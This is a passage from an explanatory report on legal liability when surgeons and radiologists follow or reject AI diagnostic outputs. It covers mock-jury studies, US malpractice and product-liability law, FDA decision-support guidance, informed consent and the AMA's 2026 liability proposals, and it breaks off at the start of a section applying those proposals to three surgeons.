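Some extra blame seems fair, because a radiologist who gets a warning has a reason to look again that a radiologist without AI doesn't have. The strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are right, which most participants weren't told.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

The table uses two error rates. The false discovery rate is the share of an AI's positive results that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its negative results that are wrong. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, flags 100 and clears 900. If 50 of the flagged scans show no bleed, the false discovery rate is 50%. If 9 of the cleared scans do contain a bleed, the false omission rate is 1%. Bernstein's team gave the 50% false discovery rate to a group of mock jurors whose AI had flagged the abnormality, and the 1% false omission rate to a group whose AI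 had missed it.

In the bleed case, telling mock jurors the AI's false discovery rate cut the share siding with the patient from 73% to 49%, about the same share as with no AI. Telling them the false omission rate cut it from 50% to 34%. In the cancer case, the changes were only 6 and 7 points, and with about 136 people in each group, either could be due to chance. The cancer case is closer to a surgeon's, so a surgeon's lawyer shouldn't count on error rates to persuade a jury.

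The researchers suggest that hearing about one fallible reader makes people more forgiving of another. But the AI's error rates are also relevant evidence. If an AI that rarely misses a bleed has missed this one, the scan was probably hard to read. If half of its flags are false, dismissing one looks less reckless.

Participants may have been too forgiving of radiologists who called flagged scans normal. A false discovery rate of 50% means a flagged scan has a 50% chance of cancer before the radiologist looks at it. Suppose radiologists call 20% of flagged cancers and 95% of flagged healthy scans normal. A flagged scan they call normal would still have about a 17% chance of cancer. At that level, both lung nodule guidelines recommend more than repeat CT scans.

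The false discovery rate also depends on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned. In the example of 1,000 scans, 59 patients have a bleed. If bleeds were a tenth as common and the AI's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 91% of its flags would be false. A jury that hears a manufacturer's figure instead of one from the radiologist's own hospital could greatly overestimate or underestimate how often the AI's flags are false.

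### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

In March 2026, Bernstein, the law professor Brian Sheppard and colleagues published a second experiment in *Nature Health*. In the case, as AJMC (2026) describes it, a 50-year-old has signs of a stroke. The treating doctor orders a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that would make a bleed worse. The AI flags the scan, but the radiologist misses the bleed.

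Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 participants each judged one of two versions of a case. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, reaching the same conclusion both times. AJMC reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

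AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine, but that doesn't fit this case, because the radiologist overruled the machine. More likely, participants gave credit for looking twice, or for forming a judgement before the AI could influence it. Testing which of these mattered would take a third group in which the radiologist reads the scan twice with the AI's result on the screen both times. The experiment also had no version without AI. The 53% is close to the 56% for the bleed without AI in the earlier study, but the two studies used different participants and different texts.

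A surgeon could do the equivalent by writing down her own estimate before opening the model's output. This takes time, and the record could count against her. If she first wrote that a lesion was probably benign, then saw 99% and removed benign tissue, her notes would show that she had abandoned a correct judgement. Neither experiment tested how jurors react to such notes.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

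Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer studied a treatment decision in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who needs chemotherapy. The hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose. This makes four versions, and the treatment harms the patient in all of them. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

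Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. The average ratings were:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
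| Standard, accepted | standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the American results from 2020, following the AI's advice added 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had advised it. Following the AI therefore added nearly twice as much as giving the standard dose, even when the alternative was five times that dose.

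By 2023 the same two effects were 0.42 and 0.29. The pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect of the AI's advice had shrunk to about a third of its earlier size. This may be because attitudes to AI had changed, or because the question was worded slightly differently.

In the first study, Tobia and colleagues excluded 704 of 2,060 participants, nearly all for failing comprehension checks. This left 595 people in the two groups where the doctor rejected the advice, compared with 761 where the doctor accepted it. That could bias the comparison, but the results were similar with everyone included.

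The German doctors' views are relevant because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors were more lenient overall and gave similarly high ratings to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice, whichever dose it recommended. All 248 worked at academic hospitals, and the small sample makes the estimated differences between their groups imprecise.

### Are the two sets of results compatible?

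The main finding across the mock-jury studies is that a doctor who rejects an AI's advice and turns out to be wrong gets more blame, especially if the advice matched normal practice.

Tobia's and Bernstein's studies seem to conflict over whether agreeing with the AI protects a doctor. Tobia and colleagues conclude that accepting standard advice reduces the risk of liability, while the radiologists in Bernstein's first study gained no clear benefit when the AI had made the same mistake. But Tobia's experiment had no version without AI, so the gap it found between accepting and rejecting advice could come from a reward for accepting, a penalty for rejecting, or both. Bernstein's group without AI suggests that, for a missed diagnosis, most of the gap comes from a penalty for rejecting. Treatment advice could work differently, and nobody seems to have repeated Tobia's experiment with a version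 without AI.

The studies also differ on what a doctor can say in her defence. In Tobia's scenario, a doctor who rejected the 4,500 mg dose could point to the standard dose, whereas a radiologist who overlooks a tumour has no comparable accepted practice to cite. The penalty for rejecting the 4,500 mg dose was small in 2020 and not statistically significant in 2023.

Suppose a model gives a lung nodule a 99% probability of cancer, the patient is fit for surgery, and the guideline recommends an operation. A surgeon who decides to wait is rejecting standard advice, the choice that participants blamed most. If a model gives 2% for a breast lesion that surgeons normally remove, advice to leave the lesion alone is nonstandard, and Tobia's results suggest that the surgeon has more freedom to accept or reject that advice. But if she accepts it and the lesion is cancer, Bernstein's results suggest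 that the low probability may not protect her much from blame.

### From an online survey to a courtroom

Participants read a short description and answered alone. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that they had fewer details than real jurors would have. Real jurors hear opposing experts, who might explain why a competent radiologist would dismiss a particular flag. Such testimony would probably affect jurors' opinions, given how much a single error rate changed participants' opinions in the bleed case.

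Deliberation could enlarge the effect of a flag or remove it. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from Bernstein's participants in the bleed case, about 56% of juries would start with at least seven members on the patient's side without AI, and about 92% would with the AI's flag. A 17-point change among individuals can therefore have a much larger effect on which side starts with a majority, although discussion might still reverse that majority.

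A judge would also instruct real jurors on the standard of care, whereas participants in the *Nature Health* study read only a brief statement of the duty of care. Limited evidence suggests that legal instructions change few minds. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a mock-jury study of harm from generative AI, telling participants which liability rule applied raised the share of outcomes favouring the victim by only about 4 percentage points. But those rules determine who pays, and an explanation of reasonable care might have a larger effect.

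The invented lawsuits also had a single defendant, whereas a real patient might sue the hospital or the manufacturer as well. Having other defendants may not help the doctor much. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently consider doctors more liable than AI vendors or health systems.

The main difficulty in applying these experiments to surgery is that radiologists and surgeons make different kinds of decisions. Bernstein's radiologists missed something that was on the scan. A surgeon may accept that a lesion is probably cancer and still have good reasons to wait, such as the patient's heart failure or refusal of surgery. Jurors might forgive that more readily than an oversight. None of these experiments tests the opposite mistake, in which a surgeon trusts a false alarm and removes benign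 tissue. The closest comparison is Tobia's study, in which participants were fairly lenient toward doctors who accepted harmful advice.

### What a 60% and a 99% version would show

No mock-jury study appears to have varied the probability the AI displays. Bernstein's participants knew only whether the AI had flagged the scan, and Tobia's knew only which dose the AI recommended.

The closest comparison is with the groups that heard a false discovery rate. If a calibrated model's output counts as a flag, that rate is 40% for an output of 60% and 1% for an output of 99%. Bernstein's team tested only a rate of 50%, and disclosing it helped the radiologist. Disclosure would probably also help a surgeon who waited at an output of 60%. At 99% it would probably help the patient instead, because jurors would learn that the surgeon had waited on a kind of lesion that is almost always cancer.

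An experiment could test whether participants take the size of the AI's probability into account when they assign blame. The case would involve a slow-growing tumour and a risky operation, justified only if the probability of cancer is at least 80%. The surgeon decides to wait, and the lesion turns out to be cancer. Participants would read that the AI's output was 60%, that it was 99%, or that the surgeon had no AI. Waiting was the right decision at 60% but the wrong one at 99%. If participants blamed both surgeons equally, they would be reacting to the gist ("the AI said cancer") and blaming one surgeon for a sound decision. If blame rose only at 99%, they would be taking the size of the number into account. A second set of cases, in which the surgeon operates and the tissue is benign, would show whether participants excuse an unneeded operation more readily at 99% than at 60%. Detecting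 a difference between 70% and 80% of participants siding with the patient would take about 300 people per group, more than twice as many as Bernstein had.

Jurors might not take a 99% output at face value. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment on lie detection, people's ratings differed most from the AI's when it was very confident that a statement was deceptive. With the more accurate version of the AI, the average gap was 26 points, compared with 15 when it was very confident that a statement was true. But people may be reluctant to call someone a liar for reasons that don't apply to judging whether someone has a tumour.

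### Has anyone measured defensive medicine?

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid a lawsuit. Bernstein told Bettelheim he is concerned that it will increase as doctors order follow-up scans for flags they would otherwise dismiss. Some British general practitioners predict the same in the survey *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*. One expected patients to sue over tests that ChatGPT had suggested but the doctor hadn't ordered.

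Going by the Swiss mammography data described earlier, if radiologists recalled every flagged woman for fear of a lawsuit, they would make, at best, about 400 additional recalls for each extra cancer found. For surgeons, the defensive response would be an unneeded biopsy or operation.

These are predictions, and the evidence on what doctors do is mixed. Most of the doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said they would completely disregard an AI that disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. If the mock juries are a good guide, disregarding a correct AI is legally riskier than following it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted their brain-bleed software when it conflicted with their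 first impression, and only 12 found its false alarms rare enough to be acceptable. Radiologists who use this software seem to take its flags much less seriously than jurors do.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Fear of lawsuits could explain this change, but so could growing trust or a better understanding of when the software is right.

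*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the legal motive. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions, with AI results that were deliberately wrong in 12 cases. They believed that the AI's results would be saved in some sessions but not in others. If doctors fear a record of having overruled the AI, they should order more unneeded follow-up scans when the results are saved. But only eight of the wrong results were false alarms, so each session had 48 relevant readings, and a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be chance. A saved result is also a weak stand-in for the threat of a lawsuit.

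Researchers could run a better test if some states adopted the protection from liability that the American Medical Association called for in November 2026. They could measure how often doctors in those states order follow-up scans after an AI flag, before and after the law changed, and compare the difference with the trend in other states.

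## United States law: following or rejecting a model's output

American courts have no special rule for a surgeon who follows or rejects a model's cancer probability, so they would apply ordinary malpractice law, which varies somewhat between states. The patient has to prove that the surgeon owed her a duty of care, that the surgeon breached it, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. She has to show that each of these is more than 50% likely.

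Once a surgeon has accepted a patient, the surgeon's duty is rarely in dispute. A surgeon breaches that duty by giving care that falls below the standard of care, which most states measure against competent specialists nationwide, while some give weight to local practice. Jurors don't know what a competent chest surgeon would do about a nodule, so each side calls expert witnesses, usually doctors in the same specialty. The experts describe normal practice, often citing guidelines, and the jury decides whom to believe. Where competent doctors disagree, courts typically protect a doctor who followed the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession.

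A plaintiff must prove causation as well as negligence. Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass* describes an Oregon case, apparently without AI, in which a radiologist missed a mass on a woman's scans two years in a row. The jury found that the radiologist was negligent and that the negligence caused her death. Without the second finding, the family would have had no claim for her death.

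### Eight combinations of advice and response

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how these rules would apply to AI advice, depending on whether the advice matches standard care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor's response | Result for the patient | Doctor probably liable? |
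|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | yes | follows | good | no |
| Standard care | yes | rejects | harm | **yes** |
| Standard care | no | follows | harm | no |
| Standard care | no | rejects | good | no |
| Nonstandard care | yes | follows | good | no |
| Nonstandard care | yes | rejects | harm | no |
| Nonstandard care | no | follows | harm | **yes** |
| Nonstandard care | no | rejects | good | no |

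In both rows where the doctor is exposed to liability, she gave nonstandard care that harmed the patient. The likely result is the same whether the AI recommended that care or advised against it. A doctor who always gives standard care is safe from liability in every row, even when she rejects AI advice that would have helped the patient.

The law therefore favours using AI only to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. Sara Gerke, one of the table's creators, told Medical Economics (2025) that this is the safest way to use it for now. But using AI only for confirmation wastes much of what a good model could offer. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the 2019 article's argument that an AI that outperforms doctors will sometimes recommend something different from what they would do, and that doctors may reject those recommendations for fear of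 being sued.

Mock jurors were more forgiving of doctors who followed nonstandard advice than the table suggests, but jurors in a real case would hear experts testify on the standard of care before deciding.

The table fits a cancer probability only loosely, because a probability is not advice. A 99% output becomes a recommendation to operate only when someone applies a guideline or treatment threshold to it. At 60%, competent surgeons may reasonably differ over whether to operate or take a biopsy. Both choices could then be standard care, which would protect the surgeon from liability either way.

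### When would ignoring a model become a breach?

This would require a change in surgeons' habits, but not in the legal rule. A patient would need an expert to testify that competent surgeons now use this kind of model for this kind of lesion and normally act on its output. Authorisation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), guidelines and recommendations from specialty societies would make such testimony more convincing. Surgeons' habits would probably change at different times in different specialties.

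The respectable-minority rule would delay AI becoming a required part of the standard of care, because surgeons who worked without it would stay protected as long as enough respected colleagues did the same. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expect reliance on AI to become a defence for departing from usual care well before rejecting AI becomes a breach. Medical Economics (2025) reported on focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

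Most of the models described so far are far from that point. For example, a witness would struggle to testify that competent surgeons follow the Boston model for high-risk breast lesions when nobody seems to have tested it at a second hospital.

A surgeon may still breach today's standard by disregarding an output without considering it, much as she would by leaving a radiologist's report unread. She would have to consider the output but would not have to follow it.

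### A benign nodule removed at 62%

Suppose the 70-year-old woman's 13 mm nodule, which had a 62% probability of cancer, is solid. Her surgeon removes it without a biopsy, and the pathologist finds no cancer.

To prove a breach, she has to show that a competent surgeon would have tested first. The benign result does not prove this, since 38 of every 100 such nodules are benign. The American guideline supports her case because it recommends further tests up to 65%. But the surgeon's expert could reply that a guideline is not a law, that 62% is close to the cut-off, and that for a fit patient the benefit of removing a cancer far exceeds the harm of removing a benign nodule.

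She also has to show that a biopsy would probably have spared her the operation. A needle biopsy diagnoses 56% of benign nodules, according to the figures the Vanderbilt group used, so she can narrowly pass the 50% mark. Her case is stronger if the surgeon also skipped the PET scan, because a benign nodule would probably not have lit up on it, which would have pointed away from immediate surgery. Her damages would cover the pain, the lost lung tissue and any complications. They could be much larger if the surgeon removed the whole lobe without having the nodule examined during the operation.

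The surgeon can cite the stored score of 62% as evidence that cancer was more likely than not, and the patient can cite it as evidence that the surgeon knew of a substantial chance that the nodule was benign. The patient's lawyer could also ask whether about 62% of nodules with that score turned out to be cancer at that hospital. If the hospital's records showed that only 45% did, a surgeon who knew this would have had less reason to skip the biopsy.

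A written reason shows that the surgeon considered a biopsy and decided against it. She might have noted that the nodule had grown since an old scan, that emphysema made a needle biopsy risky, or that the patient wanted the nodule removed after hearing about the alternatives. Each of these could justify surgery at 62%. A note that said only "AI 62%, proceed to surgery" would weaken her position, because the guideline recommends more testing at that probability.

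### A cancer left to spread at 99%

Another surgeon sees a patient who is fit for surgery and has a nodule that the model gives a 99% probability of being cancer. He orders a repeat scan in six months, by which time the cancer has spread.

The patient can argue that waiting was nonstandard care because the guideline recommends surgery above 65%. This is the second row of the table, where the doctor rejected AI advice that was standard and correct. It is enough for her expert to say that a competent surgeon with the same scan and history would have operated, or at least taken a biopsy. The expert doesn't have to say that surgeons must follow the model.

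To prove causation, a patient must usually show that the delay in surgery more likely than not prevented her cure. Suppose prompt surgery would have cured 80 of 100 such patients and delayed surgery cures 30. Of the 70 who are not cured, prompt surgery would have cured 50, so there is a 71% chance that the delay prevented any one patient's cure. If prompt surgery would have cured only 45 of the 100, the chance falls to 15 in 70, or 21%, and the claim fails under this rule. Even then, some states let a patient recover part of her damages for a lost chance of survival. The surgeon could also argue that the cancer had already spread, undetected, when he decided to wait.

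If a surgeon is sued after rejecting a 99% output, the stored score shows that he was warned, and the software's log may show when he opened it. The score is strong evidence against him only if the model is calibrated, so his lawyer would ask whether the 99% was a tested probability or a neural network's raw score. Even if the score is unreliable, the scan may have looked alarming enough to require surgery.

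His reason for waiting matters more than the first surgeon's reason for operating, because waiting departs further from usual care. Saying only that he disagreed with the AI would not help him much. He would have a real defence if he had recorded that severe heart disease made surgery too dangerous, or that the patient had refused an operation after he told her the probability and the risk of waiting. An old scan showing that a solid nodule had been stable for two years would also be a good reason to question the output. A reason added to the record after the cancer spread would carry little weight and could damage his credibility.

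Basile, Bolcato and colleagues (2026), in *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm*, discuss the same issue in European orthopaedics. They point out that a recorded risk score replaces a general impression of "high" or "low" risk with a precise figure that the surgeon must answer for. They also expect surgeons to need stronger reasons for departing from a model's output as its data and validation improve. Both points should apply in American courts, since they concern evidence more than any particular country's law.

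The second patient is much more likely than the first to sue successfully, because her injury is worse. A surgeon who thinks only about lawsuits would therefore lean towards operating when the model outputs 62%, even where a biopsy would be better for the patient.

### Who owns the decision?

Neither surgeon could escape responsibility by blaming the software. SAGES states in its November 2025 white paper that surgeons are responsible for the decisions they make while delivering care. A surgeon who follows a flawed recommendation is negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the flaw. According to the white paper, judges have held doctors liable for relying on wrong guidelines or diagnostic software, reasoning that doctors must verify critical information themselves.

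That standard is easier to apply to some errors than others. A surgeon can notice that an automated score refers to the wrong nodule, or that the software was tested only on smokers, but she usually can't tell from a scan that a 99% output should have been 70%. If nothing about the patient or the product's instructions suggested a problem, following the output may well have been reasonable, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the developer.

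### The hospital's part

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees. Many American surgeons are independent contractors, but a patient can still sue the hospital if it presented the surgeon as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that.

The hospital can also be negligent in its own right. Courts expect hospitals to check a doctor's competence before granting privileges and at intervals afterwards, and a patient could argue that hospitals should check software in the same way. It is uncertain how far a court would accept this argument. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants the surgeon had chosen. The court left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants' safety, but noted that such a duty would be unwise if it was expensive and only repeated the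 FDA's work.

The FDA doesn't test a cancer model on each hospital's patients and scanners, so a hospital that validates the model locally isn't repeating the FDA's work. In the Swiss mammography study described earlier, the same product missed far more cancers on one make of machine than on two others. A hospital that never checked for such a difference would have a weak answer to a patient whose cancer the product missed.

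SAGES expects hospitals to check that a model suits their patients before buying it, and to audit its performance regularly. It suggests that a committee of clinicians, AI experts and patients review these systems, and that surgeons be required to have certification for particular tools. A hospital that fails to install updates, or to withdraw a model that performs badly, could breach its duty to provide safe equipment. The SAGES proposals are recommendations, but if most hospitals adopted them, an expert could cite them as the standard.

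### Why developers are hard to sue

A developer can be liable for negligence or under product liability law. A product can be defective because of its design, a fault in its manufacture, or inadequate warnings. For a cancer model, a design defect might be training data that left out a group of patients, and a warning defect might be failing to disclose that omission.

Mello and Guha (2024) summarise their *New England Journal of Medicine* review in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*. They went through 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, both inside and outside medicine. Patients often lost against developers because they could not identify a specific design flaw. Showing that the software gave a wrong answer was not enough, and most states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design existed. Courts have been reluctant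 to treat software as a product because it is not tangible.

The closest decision to a case about an AI cancer probability is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023). Screening software classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", the doctors followed its output, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the case against the doctors go to trial on the allegation that they should have examined the output more critically or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence agreement gave doctors the final decision. A similar agreement could therefore leave a surgeon as the main defendant, even if she had never seen it.

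Developers do not always win. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medication when they hadn't. Errors inside a neural network are seldom as easy to see as that defect, which was visible to anyone who looked at the screen.

Developers also benefit from the learned intermediary rule, under which the manufacturer of a prescription drug or device generally has to warn the doctor, who is then responsible for informing the patient. If the developer stated in the instructions that nobody had tested the model on part-solid nodules, it could argue that it had met its duty to warn. If it left this out, the patient would usually still have to show that a proper warning would have changed what the surgeon did.

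The last obstacle is federal pre-emption, under which federal device law overrides some state claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked claims about a heart catheter that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims about a pacemaker that had gone through the 510(k) route, which mainly requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. By 2024, almost all AI devices had used the 510(k) route and only three had premarket approval, so pre-emption protects few developers of cancer models. The Supreme Court has not decided whether pre-emption applies to devices that take a third route, De Novo, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

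A contract can also determine who finally pays. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate terms under which the developer pays for errors in the output and the hospital pays for misuse. In 2024 they thought hospitals had the bargaining power to get such terms. By October 2026, the head of the Coalition for Health AI was describing a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over responsibility for more autonomous systems (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said that health care providers were still the liable party in most states.

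### Recent claims

No American court appears to have issued a reported judgment about a model that estimates the probability of cancer. Some claims may be pending, and others may have settled privately.

The nearest surgical cases concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the nose and sinuses. Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* describes a Reuters investigation of two lawsuits by patients who had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery. One suit alleges that the manufacturer, Acclarent, set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the AI it added. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its parent company says no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries.

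On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over blacked-out parts of its documents, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The ruling did not decide who was at fault. In a cancer case, access to the developer's internal documents may be a patient's only way to learn how the developer tested the model and what it knew about the model's errors.

Patients have also begun to sue developers over advice that no doctor reviewed. In July 2026, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice had kept him from seeking treatment before a nearly fatal blood clot (Reuters, *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition*, 2026). OpenAI says that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. No surgeon shares the blame with the developer here, so the case may have little bearing on software that hospitals use.

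### When the FDA treats software as a device

The FDA oversees software that counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support from that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act, but only if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing or a genetic sequence.
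2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's age, symptoms or written scan report.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

Software that analyzes medical images fails the first criterion, even if its output comes with a clear explanation. The guidance's examples of devices include software that measures a suspected nodule and software that labels a skin lesion malignant or benign. The distinction comes from the statute, but it makes some practical sense. A surgeon can check a patient's age and smoking history, but not how a network turned thousands of pixels into a 99% probability of cancer.

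The brain tumour classifiers would probably be devices too, because they analyse patterns from a DNA sequencer. They would also have trouble meeting the fourth criterion, since the FDA considers that a doctor making an urgent decision has too little time to review the software's reasoning. One reason the FDA gives is automation bias, which it assumes gets worse with urgency. The pathology experiment described earlier was inconclusive on that point.

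A risk calculator is a harder case because, under the FDA's reading, software that gives one specific diagnostic output fails the third criterion. The January 2026 guidance keeps this reading but adds an exception. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The exception does not cover a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, or one that uses genetic data without established relevance.

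The guidance does not mention lung nodule calculators. By analogy, a Brock calculator would probably qualify for the exception if a doctor types in the radiologist's measurements. Software that measures the nodule on the scan itself is a device, even if it uses the same equation and displays the same 62%.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) both note that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". If a program turned a 99% cancer probability into "refer for surgery", its developer might plausibly claim that only one option was clinically appropriate. That claim would be much weaker at 60%, where surgery, a biopsy and a PET scan can all be reasonable.

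Software can also count as a device because its maker discloses too little about it. The guidance describes a program that reads mammogram reports and lists follow-up options, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The program fails the fourth criterion because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation. A surgeon needs much the same information to decide whether a probability applies to her patient.

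The FDA may not have reviewed a calculator that falls outside its enforcement, so a surgeon who relies on one has to find evidence for it elsewhere. The exception also does not change malpractice law, and the guidance is not binding.

### Should the surgeon tell the patient the number?

Before an operation, a surgeon has to explain what it involves, its benefits and risks, and the reasonable alternatives. A patient who wasn't properly informed can sue even if the surgery was competent, but she generally has to show that proper information would have led to a different choice and that she suffered harm.

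SAGES recommends telling the patient what role the AI played, how it could be wrong, how the surgeon checked it, and what training the surgeon has had with it. It also suggests discussing what care would involve without the AI. It does not say whether to tell the patient the probability the model gave.

There is a good case for telling the patient the model's output when it is a calibrated probability that influenced the advice. Some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others require what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Under the first test, a 38% chance that the nodule is benign is clearly important to a woman deciding whether to lose part of her lung, whether a computer or a surgeon estimated it. If the first surgeon had told her only that the nodule was "probably cancer" and never mentioned a biopsy, she might win an informed-consent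 claim even if the jury thought it reasonable to operate.

The surgeon needs to explain the 60% figure, and could say that about 60 in 100 nodules like this one are cancer and 40 are not, that the model has not seen the patient's old scans, and that a biopsy would probably settle the question. If the surgeon's own estimate is different, the patient should hear that too, with the reason. A score that is not a probability, such as Optellum's 1 to 10, would mislead the patient unless the surgeon first converted it into the corresponding cancer risk.

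## The American Medical Association's 2026 proposal to shift liability

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, wants new laws that would move much of the liability for AI errors from doctors to the companies that sell the software. Its House of Delegates adopted this policy on 9 November 2026. British doctors have made a similar demand.

According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will campaign for laws that protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. If a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable instead of the doctor. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a broader protection, which would cover doctors when a tool they used as intended injures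 a patient. The AMA also wants to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for any harmful errors that result.

Until a legislature acts, courts will keep applying ordinary malpractice law. Some of the proposal predates 2026. Nashville Medical News reported an earlier AMA policy that already placed liability on anyone who mandates the use of AI, and on developers of autonomous systems for their failures and misdiagnoses. The November policy also protects doctors who reject AI advice and holds vendors liable for defective products in general, which would include software that only advises a surgeon.

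### Who is accountable under the October frameworks

On 13 October the AMA released a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. As Kallur explains in the *National Law Review*, a health care provider should first establish what the AI does, how good the evidence for it is, and what it may do without supervision. It should then assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The framework is not binding, but KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that the AMA will use it to guide its work on liability.

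An AMA issue brief followed later that month. Its main argument, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, is that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal costs. A law that made vendors liable would achieve little if a vendor could use its contract to pass the cost back to the hospital.

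On 12 November the AMA published the proceedings of a joint forum with the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) lists the priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. Law360 reported that Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA had earlier complained to an audience that the federation's previous principles made the doctor solely liable for harm from AI, whereas the AMA favoured "shared liability". The federation's view still matters to surgeons, because protection from lawsuits would not by itself stop a medical board from disciplining them.

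The four criteria in the October framework give sensible results for a cancer model. The developer chooses the training data and knows the test results, so it should be responsible if, among the patients the model was sold for, only 45% of those given a 60% output have cancer. A hospital should be responsible if it installs the model in a clinic with very different patients and fails to check it there. A surgeon should be responsible for skipping a biopsy that a competent colleague would have ordered at 60%.

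But the criteria do not support protecting every doctor who rejects an AI's advice. A surgeon who sees a calibrated 99% probability of cancer and decides to wait has authority over the decision, controls the treatment, knows the risk, and could prevent the harm by operating. She is therefore the person most accountable under the AMA's October test.

### Applying the proposal to three surgeons

The outcomes below assume that a legislature adopts both the protection that NewsBreak reports and the one that Bettelheim reports.

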